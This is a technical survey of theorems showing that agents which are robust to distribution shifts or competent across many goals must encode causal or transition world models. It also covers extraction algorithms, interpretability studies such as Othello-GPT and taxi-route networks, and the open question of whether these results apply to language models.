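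In the machine example, the experimenter can partly solve this problem by forcing a fault with probability q and otherwise making the machine sound, so that what the agent knows about the machine no longer matters. If the agent then switches to stopping at q = 0.25, stopping must gain three times as much when there is a fault as it loses when there isn't. This works only if the agent believes the announcement and its utility depends only on the fault and its own choice.

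Locating the switch exactly requires unlimited queries. Richens and Everitt's algorithm draws values of q at random and counts how often the agent makes each choice. With 100 draws and a true switch at 0.5, the standard error is 0.05, which would give estimates of p from about 0.45 to 0.56 even for a perfect agent. Levine lists a related open problem for mathematicians, which is how many queries would suffice if each returned a single action sampled from the agent's policy instead of the exact probability of each action.

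The agent has "learned" a causal model in the sense that its policy is, as Richens and Everitt describe it, informationally equivalent to such a model, meaning that the same questions can be answered from either. Levine stresses that the theorem does not establish how, or even whether, the agent represents the model internally. A giant table listing the best choice for every shift would satisfy the theorem. A neural network has far too little room for such a table, so it probably uses a more compact representation, though this inference is not part of the theorem.

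Finally, the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will produce a robust agent. Suppose a program learns to diagnose diseases from records of diseases and symptoms. As in the example of the sprinkler and the lawn, the frequencies in the records are compatible with an arrow in either direction. To be robust to shifts in both diseases and symptoms, the program would have to learn which direction is correct, and it could never do so from more records of the same kind. Richens and Everitt describe this as a causal discovery problem hidden inside an ordinary learning problem.

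Other data can solve this problem. If the diseases become more common and new patients have different symptoms, this is evidence that the diseases influence the symptoms, even if nobody has diagnosed the new patients. Training across varied conditions can therefore give a system both an incentive to learn causal structure and the data to do so. Whether language models learn it under current training methods is a separate, empirical question.

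### When decisions change the environment

The assumption that decisions don't affect the environment excludes most of what we normally call acting. A robot moves objects, and a language-model agent edits files that it will later read. Richens and Everitt expected their theorems to extend to such cases, since they made the assumption mainly to simplify the proofs.

Matteo Ceriscioli and Karthika Mohan of Oregon State University extended the result in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (2025). They proved that agents that adapt to distribution shifts must have learned the causal model even when their actions change the environment. An earlier workshop version, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025), gives an algorithm called LearnCID.

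In one of their examples, an agent chooses 0 or 1 and scores a point if its choice matches a variable A. Its choice also influences another variable, B, and the experimenter wants to know whether B influences A. The experimenter sets B to 0 with probability q, and otherwise sets A to 1. While B is fixed, the agent's choice can't influence A through it, so the earlier method works. The agent switches from 1 to 0 at q = 5/7. At that point A must be equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the probability that A is 0 when B is set to 0 must be 0.5 ÷ (5/7) = 0.7. The same test with B set to 1 gives a probability of 0.1, so B influences A.

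This version needs a stronger form of domain dependence. For every decision, some setting of the other variables that directly affect utility must make a different decision better. Otherwise the experimenter might be unable to make the agent switch decisions.

A more serious limitation is that the experimenter must already know the direct effects of the agent's decision. LearnCID requires the variables that the decision directly influences, their other parents, and the probabilities that connect them. Ceriscioli and Mohan illustrate mediated decisions with an agent that controls a sprinkler. The agent observes the month, which affects the chance of rain, and it gains utility if the grass is wet but loses some by using the sprinkler. The experimenter would have to know in advance how rain and the sprinkler together affect the grass, which would leave little for LearnCID to recover except how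 rain depends on the month.

For an agent that acts on the world, the effects of its own actions are often the most important part of its model. The extension takes these effects as given and shows that such an agent must know about the rest of its environment. A different theorem shows that these effects can be recovered for agents that pursue many goals.

The workshop version covers only optimal agents and leaves agents with some regret to later work. The algorithm is also slow. For yes-or-no variables, the largest term in its estimated running time more than quadruples with each additional variable.

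Ceriscioli and Mohan also apply the algorithm to environments with several agents. If the other agents follow fixed policies, an experimenter may be able to recover the causal structure from one robust agent's choices, and then calculate the best policies for the others. Those choices can therefore reveal facts about parts of the environment that the agent cannot see but other agents can.

For tasks with many steps, the experimenter treats each pair of consecutive steps as a small causal influence diagram. The earlier decision becomes an ordinary variable with a fixed policy, and the experimenter studies how the agent makes the later one. If the environment follows the same rules throughout, what holds for one pair of steps holds for all of them. If the rules change, the results can mislead. For example, on two consecutive days in the rainy season, irrigation seems to have no effect on soil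 moisture because the soil is already saturated, but that conclusion would be wrong for the dry season.

The construction also keeps only the later step's reward, so the experimenter has to know what the agent would do to maximize that reward alone. An agent that plans ahead will sometimes accept a lower reward now for a higher one later, so its ordinary behaviour doesn't show this.

Outside an experiment, agents usually have to work out which shift has occurred, and observing the new conditions may not be enough. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, give the example of a fair coin that somebody alters so that it comes up heads three quarters of the time. The alteration might turn half of all tails into heads, or it might turn every tail into heads and half of all heads into tails. Both produce the same frequencies, but a clue that the unaltered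 coin would have landed heads is evidence for heads under the first alteration and for tails under the second.

In their solution, the agent assigns probabilities to both the possible shifts and the current state of the environment, and updates them after each observation. They proved that the expected value of the best plan keeps the mathematical form that standard planning algorithms rely on, so these algorithms still apply when the shift is unknown. But the agent must start with a causal model of its environment, because it could not otherwise calculate what each possible shift would lead it to observe.

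## World models implied by pursuing many goals

The 2024 theorem concerns an agent that keeps the same goal while its environment changes. An agent can also stay in one environment while people keep giving it new goals. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent that succeeds often enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment responds to its actions. Ceriscioli and Mohan had to assume that the experimenter already knew the direct effects of the agent's decisions, but the 2025 method recovers such effects from the agent's choices.

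The result also bears on an old dispute about whether intelligent behaviour requires an internal representation of the world. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that it doesn't, because the world is its own best model. Many successful systems have since used "model-free" learning, which trains a policy directly without building a separate model to predict the consequences of actions. The theorem implies that if this kind of training produces a sufficiently general agent, the agent's policy will contain a model anyway.

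### Goals, depth and failure rate

The environment is a controlled Markov process with a finite set of states. At each step the agent sees the current state s and takes an action a, and the next state is s′ with probability P_ss′(a). These transition probabilities depend only on s and a, and never change. The agent has at least two actions and can eventually reach any state from any other. A world model here is an estimate of every transition probability, with a known limit on the error.

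The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, on the next step or eventually. A sequential goal is a list of these to achieve in order, and its depth, n, is the length of the list. A composite goal lets the agent choose between several lists, and its depth is the length of the longest one. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine or find an engineer and raise the alarm. Repairing the machine takes a series of actions that must each have the right result, so if the repair is difficult, the robot may be more likely to succeed by looking for the engineer.

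The agent's policy chooses an action based on the goal and everything that has happened so far. Its failure rate is at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n,

P(success) ≥ (1 − δ) × the highest achievable P(success).

If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.25 must achieve it at least 60% of the time. Unlike regret as defined earlier, δ is a proportion, so it is just as demanding for goals that even the best agent rarely achieves.

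### Finding where the choice flips

Suppose an experimenter wants to find the probability p that a hatch opens when a robot pulls a lever. The experimenter offers the robot a goal with two options. It can press a green button and then pull the lever N times, with the hatch opening at most k times. Or it can press a red button and then pull the lever N times, with the hatch opening more than k times. There is no time limit, and the robot can always get back to the lever, so its chance of success depends only on p and on which option it chooses. For the first option, the best achievable chance is

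P(at most k) = Σ C(N, r) pʳ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ʳ,

where the sum runs from r = 0 to k and C(N, r) is the number of ways to place r successes among N tries. The second option has the remaining probability.

With invented numbers, let p be 0.3 and N be 10. The experimenter starts with a low k and raises it until the robot's choice flips:

| k | Chance of at most k | Chance of more than k | A perfect agent chooses | An agent with δ = 0.5 chooses |
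|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than k | More than k |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | More than k | Either |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | At most k | Either |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most k | At most k |

A perfect agent's choice flips at k = 3, which gives an estimate of 3/10 = 0.3. An agent with δ = 0.5 can choose any option whose chance is at least half the other's. Its choice could first flip at k = 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate will be between 0.2 and 0.4.

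The first button the robot presses reveals its choice, so it never has to pull the lever. By repeating the test for every combination of state, action and next state, the experimenter recovers the whole model. Richens and colleagues point out that this completes a set of three problems. Planning uses a model and a goal to find a policy, inverse reinforcement learning uses a policy and a model to find the goal, and their method uses a policy and goals to find the model.

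### How accurate the model must be

The theorem limits the error in the estimate P̂ of any transition probability P:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Each try adds two items to the list of sub-goals, pulling the lever and getting the right result. Pressing the button adds one more, so N tries have a depth of 2N + 1. For P = 0.5 and n = 101, which allows 50 tries, the largest possible errors are:

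| Failure rate δ | Largest error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 |

Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as it could must therefore have learned something about the environment. For a perfect agent, the limit on the error is lower than the formula gives. The agent's choice flips at the median number of successes, which is always within one of the average, so with 50 tries the error cannot exceed 1/50, or 0.02.

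However, the agent may know nothing about rare events. If the hatch opens on 1% of pulls, it will stay shut for 50 pulls in a row about 60% of the time. A perfect agent will therefore choose "at most 0" over "more than 0", as it would if the hatch could never open. The experimenter would need goals that span more pulls to tell the two cases apart.

According to the formula, the error shrinks towards zero as n grows, for any fixed δ below 1. But an imperfect agent may be unable to keep δ fixed as goals get longer, because small mistakes add up. If an agent is 99% as likely as a perfect one to get each step right, it is only 37% as likely to get all 100 steps right. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for agents that respond only to the goal and the current state. Unless such an agent is optimal, it will exceed any given failure rate below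 1 on some sufficiently deep goal.

Lu and colleagues therefore assess one transition at a time. An agent that does well on goals about the lever must have a good estimate of how the lever works, even if it is wrong about other transitions. Their test compares exactly r successes with exactly r + 1. For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 50 tries, it limits the error to about 0.04, compared with 0.07 under the original formula. But their algorithm needs the true probability to certify that the agent has learned it, so an experimenter can't use it to discover an unknown probability.

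### Agents that care only about the next step

The formula gives no useful limit at depth 1, and Richens and colleagues proved that no other method could do better for agents with purely immediate goals. Even if such an agent always chooses the best action for reaching any given set of states on the next step, its choices do not constrain any individual transition probability.

Suppose an agent wants a jammed door to open on the next step and can use a crowbar or a key. It will choose the crowbar whether the crowbar and key have success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 or of 0.2 and 0.1, so it needs to know which tool is better but not how well either works. The proof uses the extreme case in which all actions have the same effects, so every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities.

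Goals with several steps reveal more about an agent's world model because they can make the agent choose between aiming for, say, one success or three failures in a row. The right choice then depends on how likely success is, not only on which action makes it more likely.

Even given this result, a system with myopic training may need a world model. In MONA, for example, the overseer's approval can depend on an action's probable later effects, so the agent may have to learn about those effects to win approval.

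### Extracting models from simulated agents

Richens and colleagues tested the extraction method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five states. They trained agents on records of 500 to 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount of training.

They used a simpler version of the test, which compares a run of successes with a run of failures. If p is 0.3, a perfect agent prefers three failures in a row (a chance of 0.34) to a single success (0.30), but prefers a single success to four failures in a row (0.24). Those two choices are enough to establish that p is between 0.28 and 0.32. The average errors in the recovered probabilities included:

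| Steps of training | Maximum depth 10 | Maximum depth 50 | Maximum depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

The agents failed completely at some goals at every depth, however much they were trained. Their worst-case failure rate was therefore 1, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The extraction still worked well for the better-trained agents because they did well on average. As the agents learned to handle longer goals, the average error fell at about the rate the theorem gives for worst-case errors.

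The experiment provides little evidence about whether model-free training produces world models, because each agent built an explicit model from its training data and used it to plan. The extraction algorithm used only the agents' choices, so the experiment does show that an outsider can recover an agent's model from its behaviour if it has one.

The experiment also illustrates that the algorithm can recover an agent's own model even when that model is wrong. Longer goals hardly improved the results for agents trained for 500 steps, presumably because their models were poor. Richens and colleagues show that the algorithm recovers a mistaken model, with the same limit on the error, if the agent pursues its goals well according to that model. This version of the result assumes that the agent has a model, whereas the main theorem proves that it does.

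### Less causal knowledge than robustness requires

An agent can plan perfectly for every goal and still not know which of two simultaneous changes caused the other. Suppose pressing a button leaves a machine, with equal probability, either at high pressure with a warning light on or at low pressure with the light off. Both change within a single step, and the transition probabilities give only how often each combination occurs. They would be the same whether high pressure turned on the light or a fault in the light's circuit raised the pressure.

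The difference doesn't matter to an agent that can only press the button. But disconnecting the light will change the pressure only if the light was affecting it. The 2024 theorem requires an agent to perform well after interventions like this one, so the agent must know which way the arrow points. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

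The recovered model contains some causal information because it predicts the effects of the agent's own actions. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) places these predictions on the second level of Pearl's hierarchy, provided the transition probabilities describe what happens when someone sets the action from outside.

Nayebi also shows that the third level, counterfactuals, still cannot be recovered. Two environments can have identical transition probabilities but differ in what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, as with the two models of the watered lawn.

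### How much can one ordinary goal reveal?

The test goals are peculiar, such as having a hatch open at most three times in ten. An agent that handles all such goals well has come close to stating the probability that the hatch opens. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, call this class of goals unnatural. Richens and colleagues can reply that the agent only chooses between two options and that other sets of goals would probably work too, but they don't identify a set of everyday tasks that would be enough.

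Harwood and colleagues instead study an agent with one ordinary goal, maximizing a reward that depends on the state. The agent sees the full state, has no memory, always takes the same action in a given state and behaves optimally. They ask how much an observer who initially knows nothing about the transition probabilities would learn from the agent's policy.

With S states and A actions there are Aˢ possible policies. Any two policies can trade places if we swap the effects of the actions on which they differ, and the swapped environment is just as likely as the original. Each policy is therefore optimal in an equal share of all possible environments. Learning which one is optimal gives the observer

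log₂(Aˢ) = S log₂ A bits

of information about the environment. The figure is the same for every reward that is not equal in all states. It also doesn't matter whether the agent maximizes its total reward over a fixed period, a discounted total or a long-run average.

For 20 states and 5 actions, the theorem implies that an optimal policy contains about 46 bits of information about the environment. Writing down the policy also takes about 46 bits, so all the information in it is about the environment. This is far from a complete model, because the environment has 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 independent transition probabilities.

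The figure holds even for an agent that maximizes only its next reward, as long as it could start in any state. This is consistent with the result about immediate goals, because the information is about which action is best in each state, not the size of any one probability. Harwood and colleagues leave open how much information a nearly optimal policy contains, which is the more relevant question for trained systems.

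### Agents that act at random or fail at some goals

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation, but many trained systems choose partly at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to such agents if δ is below 0.5. This kind of test needs that limit because an agent that chose between the two options by tossing a coin would always succeed at least half as often as a perfect agent, and its choices would reveal nothing.

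Random agents also reveal less when δ is below 0.5. For a transition probability of 0.5 and a depth of 101, Cifuentes's formula limits the error to 0.11 at δ = 0 and 0.18 at δ = 0.4. The original formula's limits are 0.07 and 0.09.

Cifuentes also proves that the agent only has to handle goals that offer a choice between two sequences, one of successes and the other of failures, as in the experiment by Richens and colleagues. By comparison, the option "at most 25 successes in 50 tries" covers hundreds of trillions of sequences. For agents that don't act at random and have δ below 0.5, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to log n / n, which is faster than the 1/√n in the original formula. This weakens the objection that the theorem applies only to agents with implausibly broad abilities, though the goals remain artificial.

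Nayebi relaxes the requirement that the agent do reasonably well at every test goal. The agent only needs a low average failure rate across the test goals, and its choices can be random. This is closer to the experiment, where agents failed completely at some goals but did well on average.

Nayebi's guarantee is correspondingly weaker. It bounds the average error across all transitions, not the error for each one, and part of the bound depends on the average failure rate and doesn't shrink as the number of tries grows. For example, an agent could know nothing about 2% of the transitions, fail at the goals that involve them and still have an average failure rate of only 2%. Longer goals wouldn't help the experimenter learn about those transitions, because the agent has no knowledge of them.

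### When the agent cannot see the whole state

Richens and colleagues left open what an agent must learn if it sees only part of its environment. Cifuentes proves that the result for random policies still holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, which is surprising because such an agent can never tell which state it is in.

This is because the goals refer to the true, hidden states and have no time limit. After pressing a button, the robot can wander at random until it happens to pull the lever enough times. It only needs to know p when it chooses a button, and it may achieve the goal without noticing. Cifuentes acknowledges that the result might fail if the robot also had to be quick. The result can also fail if the goals refer to what the agent observes. In a world where everything looks the same, such goals require no knowledge of how the hidden states change, so nobody could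 recover the true dynamics from an optimal agent's behaviour.

Nayebi gives an example where the observations do vary. Two hidden starting states look identical, but one leads to a meter that always reads 0 and the other to a meter that always reads 1, whatever the agent does. The first state has a probability of 0.6 in one environment and 0.9 in another. The agent can bet for or against any statement about the future readings, such as "the next three will all be 0". It should bet for a statement that would be true if every reading were 0, and against any other. This rule is the same in both environments, so an experimenter cannot use the agent's bets to tell the environments apart, even though the correct predictions differ.

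The experimenter can solve this problem by offering a lottery as the alternative. If the agent prefers betting on a reading of 0 to a lottery with a 70% chance of winning, but prefers a lottery with an 80% chance to that bet, the probability of the reading must be between 0.7 and 0.8. By Nayebi's formula, with ten evenly spaced lotteries and perfect choices, the typical (root-mean-square) error is at most 0.05.

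The experimenter recovers predictions about observations this way, but not the hidden dynamics that produce those observations. If two environments have different hidden dynamics but always produce the same observations after the same actions, an agent that bets on observations should behave identically in both, so no test of this kind could distinguish them.

Nayebi also proves that an agent in a partly hidden environment needs a certain kind of memory. Suppose a robot is facing one of two identical doors, and the only clue to which one is the route it took. There is a 90% chance that a charger is behind one door and a 10% chance that one is behind the other. If the robot's memory doesn't distinguish the two routes, it has to bet the same way at both doors, and its average failure rate on these bets will be at least 0.44. To keep its failure rate low, the robot therefore has to remember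 any differences in its past that call for opposite, confident predictions, but it can forget differences that don't affect its bets.

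## Whether the theorems apply to trained language models

According to the theorems about world models, an agent's policy determines a model of its environment if the agent is competent across enough shifts or goals. To apply the theorems to a language model, we have to know whether it meets this condition and what it means for a policy to "contain" a world model. The phrase can mean several things, and the theorems establish only the weakest.

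### Recoverable, represented and used

Consider again the language-model agent that saves its report with a tool that overwrites files. Someone who claims that it has a model of the tool could mean any of the following:

- The model is recoverable. An observer could work out from the agent's choices that saving erases the old text, perhaps because the agent makes a copy first whenever the old text matters.
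- The network represents the model. Some pattern in its internal activity stands for the fact that saving erases the old text.
- The network uses the model. It makes the copy because of that pattern, so changing the pattern would change its choice.

Both theorems prove only that a model can be recovered. Richens and colleagues write that the world model is "encoded in the agent's policy, not its specific use", and make no deeper claims about what the agent knows. The 2024 theorem has the same limit, since even a giant table of correct choices would satisfy it.

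Conversely, a network could have an accurate model of its environment but plan so badly that nobody could recover that model from its choices. Richens and colleagues accept that their method may therefore underestimate what an agent knows, and that examining the agent's internal activity might reveal a model that their method misses.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a world model. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that researchers apply the term to video generators, learned simulators and even policies. Richens and colleagues use it to mean something that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. By that standard, a network that represents only the current position in a board game does not have a world model.

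### Are language models competent enough?

Current models do very well on average but still occasionally fail at easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each question belongs to a group of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. The researchers contrast these failures with AI's achievements in mathematics, including formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids.

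On an easy question, the best achievable success rate is close to 100%, so a model that answers correctly three times in four has a failure rate δ of about 0.25. In the 2025 theorem, δ must be at least as high as the model's failure rate on its worst goal, so the theorem guarantees nothing about a model that always fails at even one goal, however high its average score.

However, the exam measures something different from the theorem's premise. It contains single questions but no long goals, and only eight of the 544 questions test causal and counterfactual reasoning. Models also fail it more often than they would fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in four tries.

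The most relevant evidence on whether the 2024 theorem applies is the experiment by Singh and colleagues on changed environments. The theorem concerns agents that know which shift has occurred. When the researchers told language-model agents what had changed, the agents recovered most of the performance they had lost. This suggests that they were partly robust to known shifts, but the theorem requires low regret under every shift in a very large set.

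No test could check every goal in the 2025 theorem directly because, as Cifuentes points out, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth. The proof needs only a small subset of them, but nobody appears to have tested a language model on that subset.

The environments of language-model agents don't fit the assumptions well either. The 2025 theorem assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other and that the environment's rules never change. But a language-model agent can't take back an email it has sent, and the websites it uses may change.

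### Failure is not proof of ignorance

If a language model falls short of these premises, the theorems guarantee less, but the model may still have a world model. The theorems show that competence requires knowledge, but an agent with that knowledge can still fail for other reasons. In Kelly and colleagues' results, 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception. A model that miscounts the steaming mugs may still know what hot coffee does. Given several tries, the five best models also got at least one right answer in every family, which suggests that they had the necessary abilities but used them inconsistently.

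Lu and colleagues' method assesses one transition at a time. They make no claim about transitions where an agent does badly, because the cause could be either poor planning or a wrong model. They also prove that if an agent does badly at a set of goals, there is an inaccurate model of the environment in which the same behaviour would count as competent. An observer who assumed that the agent was competent could then recover the wrong model.

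An agent with uneven knowledge can still know enough for a particular task. Lu and colleagues tested this in a maze with 625 squares, with an agent that planned routes using a model estimated from random wandering. When they placed a key and a door where their method had certified the agent's knowledge, it took nearly optimal routes to both. When they placed a pen and paper at uncertified locations, it often got stuck in loops. They did not test a language model, but they suggest that tasks on the web have similar bottlenecks, such as logging in or submitting an order. A guarantee about those steps would be valuable even if the agent misunderstood much of the rest of the site.

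### Partial world models

*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the theorem that allows for both limited knowledge and occasional failure. An affordance is an action that will have its intended result in the current state. For example, picking up a block is an affordance for a robot arm when its gripper is next to the block and nothing is on top of the block, but not when the gripper is across the room. The theorem concerns only what the agent must know about affordances.

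The agent must be good at tasks with up to n steps. Let ζ be an acceptable shortfall in its probability of success, compared with the best possible agent, and let δ now be the largest chance that it exceeds this shortfall on a given task. For any positive ε, the error in a transition probability recovered from its policy satisfies

P(error ≥ φ + ε) ≤ ρ^(nε) / (1 − ρ),

where φ = ½√((1 + ζ) / (n(1 − ζ))) and ρ = 2√(δ(1 − δ)). With n = 100 and both ζ and δ equal to 0.1, the chance of an error above about 0.16 is at most 1.5%. If δ reaches 0.5, the formula no longer gives a useful limit.

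This premise is more realistic than success at every goal, but the proof assumes that failures on different tasks are independent. Language models' failures tend to cluster, as the visual errors in Kelly and colleagues' exam illustrate. If a model fails at every task that involves a particular action, testing it on more of those tasks will not average out the error.

Khetarpal and colleagues also used a language model to help a simulated robot arm move blocks close together. The language model predicted the result of each action, and a separate search program used the predictions to look for a good plan. In one version, the program considered every action. In another, the language model first listed the actions it judged possible, and the program considered only those. A third version used a correct list supplied by ordinary code. With three blocks, the averages over four runs were:

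| Actions considered | Search score | Simulations needed | Calls to the language model | Steps to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | More than 4 | 40 | More than 10 |
| Those the language model listed | 3.75 | 2.75 | 43.25 | 5 |
| Those on the correct list | 5.0 | 2.5 | 15.75 | 2 |

The restricted search also did better than the full search on harder tasks. With five blocks, its plans earned an average reward of 1.56, compared with 0.79. With seven blocks, the averages were 0.21 and −0.84.

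Some of this advantage comes from ruling out useless actions, which would help even if the language model predicted the results of all actions equally well. If 20 actions are available at each step, there are 160,000 possible sequences of four actions, but only 625 if only five actions are worth considering. In another test, Khetarpal and colleagues replaced the language model's predictions with a perfect simulator, and the search still failed badly when the list of possible actions was wrong.

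In the experiment, the researchers asked a language model for predictions and gave them to a search program. They did not recover a model from an agent's choices, so the experiment does not test the theorem. It shows that the predictions can be useful to a planner, but not that a language-model agent relies on similar predictions when it chooses for itself.

### Othello and the evidence from inside networks

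Researchers have to examine a network's internal activity to find out whether it represents and uses a model. The best-known early example of this work is *Emergent World Representations* (2022), in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-style network, now known as Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The network learned to predict legal moves without being given the board state or the rules.

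Li and colleagues trained probes to decode what was on each square from the network's activity. When they changed this activity to represent a different board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the new board. This worked even for boards that could not arise in a real game. The alignment researcher Neel Nanda later found that the board's representation was linear, meaning that a weighted sum of the network's activity was enough to determine what was on a square.

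The interventions are strong evidence that the network used its representation of the board. Richens and Everitt compare this representation to a causal model because it supported correct predictions in situations outside the training data. But the probes detected only the current state of the board, not a separate model of how each move changes it, which is the subject of the 2025 theorem.

Richens and colleagues raise another concern about using interventions to show that a network has a world model. If researchers assume that the network will respond sensibly when they alter its representation, they assume competence under interventions, which by the 2024 theorem already implies a causal model. The argument would then be circular. This objection is weaker against the Othello experiment, because the researchers measured the network's response instead of assuming it.

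Evidence of this kind is harder to get for general language models. The maze study by Arghal and colleagues supports the claim that GPT-OSS-20B represents its surroundings, but it does not show that the model uses the map the probes found. Sen Sharma and colleagues changed a coding model's behaviour by altering its representation of the next sub-goal, not its representation of the environment.

### Good predictions from incoherent maps

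A network can also predict well without a coherent world model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The networks almost always proposed legal turns and usually found valid routes between intersections.

The researchers then tested whether the networks tracked the current location along a route. If two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, a network should allow the same continuations for both. If the routes reach different places, it should distinguish between them. The networks often failed these tests. When the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the networks' outputs, it included streets that do not exist and could not be built, some of them crossing over others.

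The errors mattered little on ordinary journeys, but Vafa reported that closing just 1% of the streets reduced accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%. The 2024 theorem would lead us to expect this, because an agent would need an accurate map to do well under every such change but might not need one to do well only in familiar conditions.

Vafa and colleagues also applied similar tests to Othello networks and found that one trained on randomly generated games had a much more coherent model of the game than one trained on championship games. Strong players avoid most of the positions that random play reaches, so their games reveal less about the rules.

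In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and other colleagues used what they call an inductive bias probe, which tests how a trained network generalizes from a small amount of data about a new task. A network trained on simulated orbits predicted the paths of planets accurately. But when the researchers trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravity. The formula that best fitted its answers made no physical sense and changed when they used a different sample of solar systems.

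They also found that Othello networks tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. This makes sense for networks trained only to predict the next move, since the differences between such boards don't affect which moves are legal next. Therefore, even if a probe can read some features of a board, that doesn't show that the network will rely on the whole board in a new task.

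These were specialized networks, much smaller than today's language models and trained on far narrower data. The results show that a network can predict accurately without a coherent world model, but they don't establish how coherent the world models inside current language models are.

### Training language models to predict environments

Developers can also train a language model specifically to predict how an environment will respond to actions. According to Zhu, ordinary text prediction already teaches a model some of this, because many texts describe actions and their consequences. Learning to continue these descriptions partly involves learning what actions do.

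*From Word to World* (2025) studied language models as simulators of text-based environments. It found that more complex environments required larger models and more data, and that models needed exposure to a wide range of behaviour and environments to cope with distributional shift. This fits the difference between the two Othello networks. It also found that agents could use the predictions to check risky actions before taking them and so avoid irreversible mistakes.

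*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents a language model trained to simulate the environments in which language-model agents work, and cites the 2025 theorem as a reason for building it. The theorem supports this project only indirectly. It implies that a sufficiently general agent already has the information a world model contains, not that training an explicit world model will make an agent more capable. But Richens and colleagues also see the theorem as a reason to build explicit models, arguing that if an agent has to learn how its environment works anyway, developers might as well tackle that problem directly.

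### Why nobody has extracted a model from a language-model agent

Nobody appears to have run either extraction algorithm on a language-model agent. One obstacle is the number of queries. For example, an agent with ten tools and 20 files, each either up to date or not, has 2²⁰ (about a million) possible states and about ten million pairs of state and tool. Asking 50 questions about a single outcome of each pair would take more than 500 million queries. A partial model limited to the few transitions that matter for a task would need far fewer.

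Researchers may also need to repeat each query, because language models choose partly at random. If a model answers immediately, a researcher with access to its output probabilities can read off how likely it is to choose each option. But if it reasons first, its choice can depend on the reasoning it happens to generate, so the researcher would have to sample many responses.

Another obstacle is deciding what the states are. In a grid world, they are the squares. For an agent that answers emails, they might include the contents of the inbox, the recipients' opinions and what happened in yesterday's meeting. The 2025 algorithm requires goals that refer to specific states, and the 2024 procedure requires an experimenter who can intervene on every relevant variable, including those the agent cannot see. Leaving out an important variable could produce a model that looks sound but is misleading.

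The experimenter also has to know what the agent is trying to achieve. If a language model stops a machine because its training made it cautious, rather than because it thinks a fault is likely, the experimenter will infer too high a probability of a fault. Putting a goal in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the model will pursue only that goal.

Smolin and Wilder come closest to an extraction, since they inferred a language model's beliefs from its answers. But these beliefs concerned individual cases, such as whether a patient had kidney disease, not how an environment responds to a sequence of actions. Richens and colleagues suggest starting with reinforcement learning agents that already accept goals in the formal language their theorem uses. This would avoid some of the difficulties, but it would not test a language model.

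### The causal parrots objection

In *Causal Parrots* (2023), Matej Zečević and colleagues argue that language models can talk about causes without understanding them. The models' training text contains many causal facts, such as that a place's altitude affects its temperature, and a model can answer a question about altitude correctly by repeating them. Zečević and colleagues suggest that language models learn correlations between such statements, which can look like causal reasoning when the right statements are in the training data.

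There is good reason to doubt that high scores on causal quizzes prove a language model has a causal model. Richens and Everitt acknowledge that language models had achieved the best results on causal reasoning benchmarks, while researchers still disagreed about whether the models were doing genuine causal reasoning.

Keeping regret low across all the shifts the theorems require is much harder than passing a quiz on causal facts, and an agent could not do it just by reciting those facts. In the earlier example of the faulty machine, an agent might have read, correctly, that high pressure causes faults, but this isn't enough to decide when to stop the machine. If the agent always stops it at high pressure, it loses 1 whenever someone has made the machine sound. If it never stops it, it loses an average of 2.2 at high pressure when nobody has interfered. To keep its regret low under every mixture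 of these conditions, the agent needs to know roughly how likely a fault is at high pressure.

A defender of the parrot argument could reply that the training text might also contain the probability, or even a list of the right choices. If a model could combine such statements to choose well under every shift, its policy would determine a causal model, and the theorem would be satisfied. But the theorem concerns only what information the model's answers contain, and the parrot objection is about how the model produces them. The theorem would therefore not show whether the network understood the machine or had memorized an enormous number of answers.

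Learning from text does not rule out causal knowledge. Observations alone usually can't determine which way a causal arrow points, but text also includes reports of experiments, repairs and accidents. A language model can therefore learn the results of other people's interventions without intervening itself.

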